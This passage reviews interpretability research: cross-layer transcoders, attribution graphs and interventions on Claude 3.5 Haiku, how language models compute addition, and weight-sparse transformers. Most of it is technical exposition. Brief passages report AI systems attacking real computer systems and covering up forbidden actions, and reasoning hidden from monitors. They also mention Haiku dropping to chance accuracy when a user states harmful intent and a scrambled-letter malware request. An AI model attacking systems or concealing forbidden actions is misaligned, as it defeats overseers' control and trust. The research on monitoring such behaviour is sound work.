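$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

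where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output, $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ joins everything that feature $i$ writes into one long vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, a feature that is already strong costs little more if it gets stronger. The penalty therefore works more like a count of active features than the one Marks and colleagues used.

Cross-layer transcoder features write to several layers, which makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with features in layer 1.

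| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and those on which it was at least 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The figure is only for the 18-layer model, and the larger error for Haiku suggests that its transcoder is a less accurate substitute for the MLPs.

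### Building the graph

The replacement model changes the answer half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, freeze its attention weights and the divisors in its normalisation layers, and add an error term to each MLP output to correct the transcoder's mistakes. The error terms guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

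Freezing these parts makes the path between any two features linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ carries that vector through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads to the target's layer and token position, and $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target reads.

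The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term, and its threshold is 4. The total is 5.5, so the feature is active. Without the 3 from "Texas", the total would be 2.5 and the feature would be off.

Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible output tokens and the error terms. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any chain that leads back to one stops there.

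Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute edge values and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence left in the graph. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

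In the last step, the researchers manually sort features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group" as "DAG", and three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The three form one group because only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method covered every kind of grouping they needed.

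### Measuring the quality of a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than from error nodes. It is unrelated to the knockout test of the same name. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

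For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from the tokens and 20% from another error node. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. With four such steps, the replacement score would be 0.41.

| One prompt, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
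| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for graphs before pruning. On another prompt, pruning at the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while a milder setting left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87. The diagrams in the two papers are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues don't score them, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features indicating that the prompt is about mathematics.

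A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. They typically multiply the activations in a group of features by a negative number and measure what happens to other groups and to the output. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated individual features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects on other features. When they made the same changes in the original model and its local replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

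The tests of whole groups are fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed during these tests and usually reported the layer range with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues add that some effects on intermediate features agree with the graph by construction, so they rely most on changes in the model's output.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first identifying Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both the "Texas" and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that skips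 "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the routes separately. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In their most specific test, the researchers recorded which features represented California when the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked, but some of these swaps needed larger changes to the activations.

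The swap is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state to find the capital. Transluce found similar groups of neurons for the same question in Llama-3.1-8B, using a different scoring method, so the two-step route doesn't seem to be an artifact of the transcoder.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since a language model produces one token at a time.

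To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at each token, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The features also affected the words between the line break and the final word. The "rabbit" features promoted features that come before comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different phrase that could end in "habit".

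In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" and let the model write the whole second line. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line was about a bot named Claude "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". Another "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "hare", so these features may represent the animal as well as the word.

These experiments show that features at the line break can determine how Haiku writes a line, but they provide less evidence about how often Haiku uses those features when researchers don't intervene. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always choose an ending in advance, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the words.

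### How often the graphs were informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose to present cases where the method worked, and say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The cases therefore show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are.

Some failures come from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capital letters to ask the model for malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

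The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. When Haiku recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, features for the known person suppress "can't answer" features. The researchers found this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, for whom the "can't answer" features stay on. Without such a comparison, they would have had to guess which of the millions of inactive features mattered.

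A third problem is that many features are too specific. No single feature was active on all twelve test prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Individual features also tended to cover fewer cases as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder may reconstruct the model better and still be harder to interpret. Connections that hold across prompts would help, but the transcoder's weights include many strong links between features that are never active together.

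### Explaining where heads attend

The most serious gap comes from freezing attention. The original graphs show what a head copied but not why it attended to the token it copied from, so they can't explain induction. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally" and omits the matching step that defines an induction head.

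Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in this step four months later. If the residual stream at the current position $t$ is a sum of features with strengths $f_i$ and directions $v_i$, and the stream at an earlier position $s$ has strengths $g_j$, a head's attention score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\; v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

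The largest terms show which pairs drew the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues call them query-key attributions.

They also had to work out which heads carry each edge. With transcoders this is impractical, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through a chain of heads. But edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear.

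In the Aunt Sally example, one set of heads records at the "Sally" position that the previous word was "Aunt". These heads match first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. Small models use the same two-step structure, but Haiku's heads match partly on meaning, as Olsson and colleagues had suspected for large models.

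The intervention covered between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that so many were necessary because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

The new method also explained how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show why the model chose that option. Query-key attributions showed that attention heads matched "correct answer" features on the right option with features that represent the need for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to a wrong option shifted the model's answer.

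The method explains the scores of individual positions, but each final attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowers the scores of the others, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

### Multiple-choice questions with a harmful purpose

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) used these attributions to study a case in which Haiku gives wrong answers. The model answered all 129 of the study's two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt included a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer.

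They traced the drop to attention. Harm-detecting features on the key side combined with refusal features on the query side to lower the attention scores of the correct answer. Steering one refusal feature negatively brought accuracy back to 93%.

An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that always identified the right option and then chose the other one would score close to zero. The figure therefore fits the explanation that the heads that normally find the answer can no longer do so. However, a model that answered half the questions normally and reversed its answer on the rest would have about the same average, so the figure doesn't rule that out. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but it does show that the addition to the method was useful, because graphs with frozen attention would have missed the mechanism.

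### When a transcoder learns a different mechanism

A transcoder could also reproduce an MLP's output perfectly while computing it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example. The original network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU neurons per input. Most of the training inputs are random, but 5% are copies of one point, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0. A transcoder trained on this data learned a feature, absent from the original network, that detects the repeated point and produces the whole output for it. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active feature replaces three.

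The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorising feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the result to the first three outputs. On the repeated point, the feature correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If $x_1$ rises to 1.1, it gives 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1, while the original network gives 1.1, 1 and 1.

Olah therefore tried penalising differences between the two networks' Jacobians, which record how each output responds to a small change in each input. This removed the memorising feature. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and doubts that the Jacobians should match perfectly in real models, where superposition probably blurs the Jacobian.

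*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found that transcoders that write to several layers can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits, a flaw specific to this design. The paper demonstrates this on a hand-built network that takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1, and outputs whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The network's first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. For each input combination where both pairs differ, one first-layer feature wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer.

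The training objective favours this shortcut. Following the real steps takes three active features on such an input, one for each pair and one for the conclusion, while the shortcut takes one. Writing to an extra layer adds little to the penalty, which uses the length of all the vectors a feature writes, joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a joined length of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, compared with 2 for two separate features. In the original network, removing the second-layer neuron destroys the answer, but the transcoder's graph has no node for that step.

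The evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained separately for each layer had similar numbers throughout. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the graph from separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not. On a similar prompt about capitals, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. They count the shorter paths as an advantage, but the model may actually perform some of the missing steps.

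This bias hides intermediate steps instead of inventing them, so it doesn't undermine the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph, and the swap confirmed that step in Haiku itself. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, since a cross-layer transcoder could produce a shortcut even if the model had none.

### Replication on a known mechanism

Researchers can check the method on a behaviour they have already explained. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced the comparison to particular MLP neurons. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which matched the model's tokens 59% of the time, and built an attribution graph for a prompt about a war that began in 1711.

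The most influential features promoted larger numbers, but they depended less on the start year than the neurons did. The strongest input to the answer "18" promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 90. Other features were very narrow, including one that affected the output only when the start year was 11. A fairly influential one favoured small numbers, which works against the task. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones and also responded to phrases like "pros and cons".

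The graph therefore led to relevant features quickly, but not to the tidy mechanism that researchers had found by hand. Differences in method may explain part of this. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation, while the earlier study combined many prompts. A narrow feature for the year 11 is less surprising when the graph comes from a single prompt containing the year 1711.

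Other groups have built versions of the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results, these versions reproduced many of the original findings.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

Attribution graphs were part of a long-term effort to explain whole models in terms of their components. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from that goal in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues published that December, describes a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI turns out well. The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems.

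In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same month, Nanda (2025) argued that interpretability researchers should show that their work is useful on current models, without waiting for a complete understanding of them. Nanda's example was an Anthropic study of whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises when someone is testing it, in which simple steering of the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

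Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why a model acted as it did in a particular incident. The team still does basic research, but some of it now describes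 models at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

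## Addition in large language models

Large language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with many other skills, so they may not add the way grokked networks do. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 describe how a model computes a sum such as 36 + 59. They agree that the model combines several partial answers, but disagree on whether this is one algorithm or a collection of separate rules.

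### Long waves and short waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.7% of the test questions correctly. When they converted the residual stream at intermediate layers into logits, the predictions between layers 20 and 30 were usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer.

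They then took the Fourier transform of the logits that each attention and MLP layer contributes to the number tokens. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, and the MLP layers also had strong waves with long periods. For 36 + 59 = 95, a wave of period 2 raises the logits of all odd numbers, one of period 5 raises those of multiples of 5, and one of period 10 raises those of numbers ending in 5. None of these separates 95 from 85 or 105, but a long-period wave with a broad peak near 95 does.

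To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) and measured accuracy:

| Layers filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. The MLP layers therefore mainly estimate the size of the sum, while the attention layers contribute most to determining the last digit.

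GPT-J and Phi-2 had similar waves without fine-tuning, when they saw only four examples in the prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create this division of labour. When GPT-J gave a wrong answer, it was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, compared with 73% for Phi-2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is weak evidence about how the two closed models add, because a model that added digit by digit and got the tens wrong would make the same errors.

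### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They modelled the residual stream at the position of a number $a$ as

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

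with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. With a single period, this formula describes a helix, because the point circles as $a$ rises steadily. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add the angles on each circle, as in the clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
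| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

If candidates are scored by cosine, the last circle alone gives the right answer, 95, but 94 scores only 0.002 lower. With all four circles weighted equally, 94 scores 2.88 lower. Among numbers below or just above 100, the next-highest scores then belong to 85 and 105, each only 0.19 lower than 95, which is consistent with the errors in multiples of 10. The number 195 ties with 95 on every circle, so only the linear coordinate can separate them.

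Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. In GPT-J, patching in the real activation of the first number raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the same number of principal components (the directions of greatest variance) and 3.09 for a polynomial.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. With only 1% of the neurons intact and the rest replaced by their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. It kept about three quarters of that performance when those neurons' inputs were replaced with fitted sums of waves.

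"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" did not identify the step in which the MLPs multiply sines and cosines to add the angles. Its evidence that GPT-J represents the answer as a helix is therefore stronger than its evidence that GPT-J calculates the answer with the clock algorithm. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J. The paper suggests this may be because Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals.

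### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied similar models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B) but reached a different conclusion. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs, with a faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for the circuit to work.

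Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each neuron against the two input numbers. Many neurons followed simple rules. In subtraction, for example, one neuron was active when the result was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. For 36 + 59, rules of this kind might be "the first number is even", "the result is between 90 and 110" and "the result ends in 5". Each rule about the result slightly raises the logits of many numbers, and 95 gets the highest logit because more of these rules apply to it. Rules about a single input often supply information to later layers instead. They call the collection of rules a bag of heuristics.

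An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The criterion was fairly lenient, requiring only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those the rule covered. The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

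Nikankin and colleagues found that, on prompts it got wrong, the model had more matching neurons on average than on prompts it got right, but they raised the right answer's logit slightly less in total. The researchers had expected the model to fail when too few rules applied.

### Size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths use the approximate sizes of the inputs to activate features for sums near 92. Together, the paths activate features for sums ending in 95. The size estimate can be inexact because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

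Reversing the sign of the "ends in 6" features suppressed the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Reversing the approximate-size features suppressed the size path and left the last digit unchanged. These results support the separation into paths, but the separation doesn't predict the exact answers. An answer of 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, which gives a final 8. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" would make the model add 6 to itself and give a final 2, but Haiku answered 91.

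The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" resembles an entry in an addition table. Haiku's graph needs such entries partly because whether a transcoder feature is active depends only on whether the total of its inputs exceeds a threshold. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums use the same four inputs and so have the same combined total. So no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A gated neuron multiplies two signals, so it doesn't have this restriction.

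*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found neurons for all ten possible last digits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and others for the tens digit, so the last-digit features are not just a product of the transcoder. One neuron's contribution separated sums ending in 1 from other sums with a score of 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its automatic description, written from ordinary text, was about the word "and" before lists, so such descriptions can miss what a neuron does in arithmetic.

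### One algorithm or many rules

Both the clock study and the heuristics study include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of model alone can't explain the disagreement. Much of it comes from how each study describes a neuron. Suppose a neuron's input follows the wave $\cos(2\pi(a+b-5)/10)$ and the neuron is active only when this exceeds 0.9. It is active exactly when the sum $a+b$ ends in 5, because the wave reaches only 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron as responding to a wave of period 10, while Nikankin and colleagues would classify it under the rule "the result ends in 5".

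The tests also don't show whether the model adds angles or combines hundreds of rules. In either case, removing this neuron would mainly harm sums ending in 5, and a helix for 95 would fit the residual stream equally well. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama-3-8B, classifies the earlier work on the helix as algorithmic and the waves that Zhou and colleagues found as heuristic, although both rely on periods of 2, 5 and 10.

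Some disagreement remains. Ameisen and colleagues note that several important features in Haiku, such as one for numbers starting with 95, can't be described as waves. They also found almost no features for the complete answer before the last layers, and they think the model uses several heuristics rather than one coherent procedure.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the neurons to the circles in Llama-3.1-8B. They first looked for small subspaces of the residual stream where swapping the contents between prompts changed the answer predictably. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either input. After it, swapping the inputs worked much less well, but they could swap the sum. Only 28 of that MLP's neurons, about 0.2%, wrote strongly to the subspace for the sum.

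These neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds a vector to the circle for its period, and the vector's length depends on the neuron's activation. For "four hours after 18:00", the vectors in each group the researchers plotted add up to one that points to 22 on that group's circle. Each neuron follows a fairly narrow pattern, as in the heuristics account, but the neurons in a group together calculate a position on a clock.

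The ablations support this. Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. Most of the extra errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The other layers were intact in all these tests, so the 28 neurons are not the complete circuit.

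Whether a model adds with one algorithm or many rules therefore depends partly on how its computation is described. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to the phrase "the addition circuit" because the circuit consists of parallel calculations, each ambiguous by itself, that give a clear answer only when combined.

### What carries over from modular addition

Llama computes the ordinary sum even on questions that seem suited to the grokked networks' method. It represents months on a circle of 12, so it could work out "six months after August" by rotating around that circle. Feucht and colleagues found that it instead adds 6 and 8 with the same 28 neurons and converts 14 to February in later layers. In the worked example in Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, the circle of period 5 adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4, and the circle of period 10 also ends at 4. Both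 results fit 4 as well as 14, so the model needs a longer period to distinguish the two numbers.

Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Conversely, inserting the result from a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases. This figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. These two numbers have the same positions on the four circles, as do 95 and 195.

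Like grokked networks, language models use several periods, each of which rules out answers that the others leave open. The periods have different origins, however. In a grokked network, the random starting weights largely determine which frequencies survive, and every circle returns to its starting point after $p$ steps. In a language model, the periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit the decimal system, and a circle of period 10 carries no information about the tens digit.

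Training on ordinary addition alone may not produce these circles. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the task from random weights, it developed no such short waves. It reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached 54%, but 100% when they gave it frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) traced these waves to text. Even a count of how often each number appears in the training data has peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Such peaks are therefore poor evidence that a model can use a number's last digit. For example, suppose a model represents each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. Numbers ending in 6 have higher digit sums on average than those ending in 5, which produces a peak at period 10. But 27 and 36 both become 9, so the sum doesn't determine the last digit.

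Fu and colleagues found something similar in models with about 300 million weights, trained on the same text. A linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak at period 10, but the probe did no better than chance on its embeddings. Finding peaks is therefore not enough, and ablations or swaps like those above are also needed.

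The tokeniser also affects what a model learns. If it splits numbers into groups of three digits, then to add 214,736 and 305,459 the model must produce 520 and 195 separately. The second group is 736 + 459 modulo 1,000, so computing it is modular addition. Fu and colleagues found that models trained only on such problems developed circular representations. When the whole answer was one token, whether these representations developed depended on the optimiser.

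Longer numbers also require carries, which modular addition doesn't have. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes each column by the sum of its digits $r_k$, the incoming carry $c_k$ and the correct output digit $s_k$. In ordinary column addition,

$$s_k = (r_k + c_k) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{k+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{r_k + c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

For 36 + 59, the units add to 15, which gives a 5 and a carry of 1, and the tens give 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The clock and Haiku's paths don't need a separate carry here, because the estimate of the sum's size already favours 95 over 85. In the six-digit example, however, the model writes 520 first, so it must already have computed that 736 + 459 exceeds 999.

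Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B must need additional steps to combine digits, because it gives each digit its own token. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites evidence of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token. The studies of waves, the helix and heuristics all used answers that fit in a single token, so they don't show how a model carries from one token to the next.

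## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

The models in the earlier sections have dense weights, so each neuron connects to hundreds or thousands of others, and researchers have to untangle these connections after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. This produced some of the most readable circuits in any language model. A replication later showed that the method for extracting these circuits can also return circuits that the model doesn't use.

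### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and they learn to predict Python code that larger OpenAI models generated. After every optimiser step, training keeps the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. If a matrix contained only 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the procedure kept half, 0.9 and −0.7 would remain. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

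The share of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Activations are mildly sparse too, since the model keeps only the largest quarter of them at most points in the network. One part, a table of how likely each token is to follow the current one, stays dense. The table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

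The zero weights also make the coordinates of the residual stream meaningful, unlike in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would replace the zeros with nonzero weights. A single coordinate, which Gao and colleagues call a residual channel, can therefore serve as a node.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders make features rarely active, but any feature may still connect to any other. With sparse weights, most pairs of neurons and channels have no connection. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes this as the method's big advantage, because it leaves no spurious connections to filter out, but calls the cost of training "terrible".

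### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it must choose whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must choose whether to follow a variable with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they prune the model with a form of mask learning. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel (one dimension of a head's queries, keys or values), or a single residual channel at a point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. Training again balances the task loss against a penalty for each node kept, but here a node is either fully in the circuit or fully out, depending on whether its trainable number is positive. This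 step function has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Each excluded node's activation is replaced with its average over the training text. The procedure then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a fixed target loss, and the researchers count the edges. They average this count over the tasks to measure how interpretable a model is, with a smaller average meaning a more interpretable model.

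The same mask applies to every prompt and token position. In announcing the paper, Gao (2025) stresses that this makes the circuits global, unlike an attribution graph, which covers one prompt.

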